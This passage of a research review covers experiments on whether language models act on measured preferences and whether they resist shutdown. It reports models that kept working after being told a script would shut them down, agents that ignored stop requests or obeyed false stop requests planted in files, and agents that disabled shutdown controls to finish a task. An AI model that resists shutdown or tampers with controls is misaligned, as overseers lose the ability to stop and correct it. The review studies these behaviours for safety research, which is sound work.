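Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences that models show in a choice test have effects outside it. They first fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The functions correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences count as coherent by the usual standard.

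The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two versions of a task, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. The judges, also language models, didn't know which version each entry was written for.

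Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since with an added plea for greater effort their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor, so consequences could also affect quality.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may normally do a task as well as the instructions seem to require, whatever they would choose in a questionnaire. The result doesn't show that measured preferences never guide behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time. But those were stated choices, whereas Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preference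 made models work harder.

The difference matters for a finding about corrigibility. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. These models might therefore resist retraining, but Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models do. To find out, researchers have to watch what models do when someone tries to stop them.

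### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

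Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Clarifying that they should do so even if it interrupted their work left Grok 4's rate at 67 percent. When the models were told that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the models. They told three models that complying meant continuing to request problems and letting the script run, and the models stopped resisting. The models also didn't resist when told that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable model. An agent that cared about its own survival should have resisted more in that case.

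Thorstad adds that the experiment used one harmless task and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a general drive for survival, but they are less reassuring about reliability, since real instructions are often unclear.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and had a model continue the recording. They used seven models and six kinds of request, inserted at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator.

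Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of recordings, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on the third, Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the Terminal-Bench 2 results and those of two further experiments on the same tasks. In one, the request was genuine, but the models could not check it. In the other, the researchers hid a false request in a file that the model read, so the right response was to carry on.

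| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

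Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to shutdown was probably caution about who was giving the order. Without the check, it looks much harder to shut down than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also ignored almost every false request, and it complied every time once it could verify the source.

Wording had a large effect here too. On Terminal-Bench 2 without the check, 31.1 percent of responses to a warning about the token budget (the amount of text the agent may process) were non-compliant, compared with 3.1 percent for a request from a human overseer. After one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

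Doubt about the source doesn't explain all the failures. On recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. The most common stated reason on those recordings was that the task came first, though a model's stated reason may differ from the real cause. In 18.5 percent of the failures, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to defer, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

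### When breaking a rule is the only way to finish

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied whether agents break rules when doing so is useful. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to save a machine-learning run that will soon end because of a cost limit. The agent can save the run's progress and ask for an extension, or it can break the rules by disabling the shutdown controls.

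Agents from ten models took this kind of shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the permitted route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

We would expect the first of these results both from an agent that interferes with controls because they stand in the way of its goal and from one that simply gives the user's request more weight than the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore use their label only for the action and make no claim about its cause.

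Neither this experiment nor the tests with inserted requests check the explanation in Thornley's First Theorem, that an agent interferes with its button because it prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed. In the theorem's setup, pressing the button always works. Biyani and colleagues instead tested whether models obey a request, which is one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. None of the seven models strictly met this condition, because none complied in every scenario.

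To test the theorem's explanation, researchers would have to measure a model's preference about shutdown separately and check whether it predicts interference. If they infer the preference from the interference, the theorem will seem to fit whatever the model does. For example, if a clearer instruction stops the interference, they can always say the instruction changed the preference.

### Which conditions have researchers tested?

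Transitivity is the only axiom in these theorems that researchers have tested directly and repeatedly on language models. They have tested completeness only by measuring decisiveness, and independence and continuity only by measuring how well expected utility fits the models' preferences overall. Cullen and colleagues trained models to satisfy neutrality, then tested them and found that they came closer to satisfying it but did not fully do so.

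Some evidence bears indirectly on Thornley's other conditions. Backward Induction requires an agent to value an action by what it leads to. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 simple two-step processes to models and found that larger models increasingly valued the first step according to where it was likely to lead. The Third Theorem assumes patience. The same researchers measured how much future money models would accept instead of $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. This is evidence about patience with money, but not about how much of its task a model would sacrifice to avoid being shut down.

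Option Set Independence concerns the effect of other available options. It is harder to assess from these data because nearly all the preference experiments used only two options at a time.

The largest omission is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the condition Thorstad expects an agent that cares about human preferences to violate. Researchers could describe two histories that differ only in whether the model tampered with its button, and ask the model which it prefers. A reliable preference for the history without tampering would be evidence that the First Theorem doesn't apply to the model. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that researchers would then have to check that the model also avoids tampering when working on a task.
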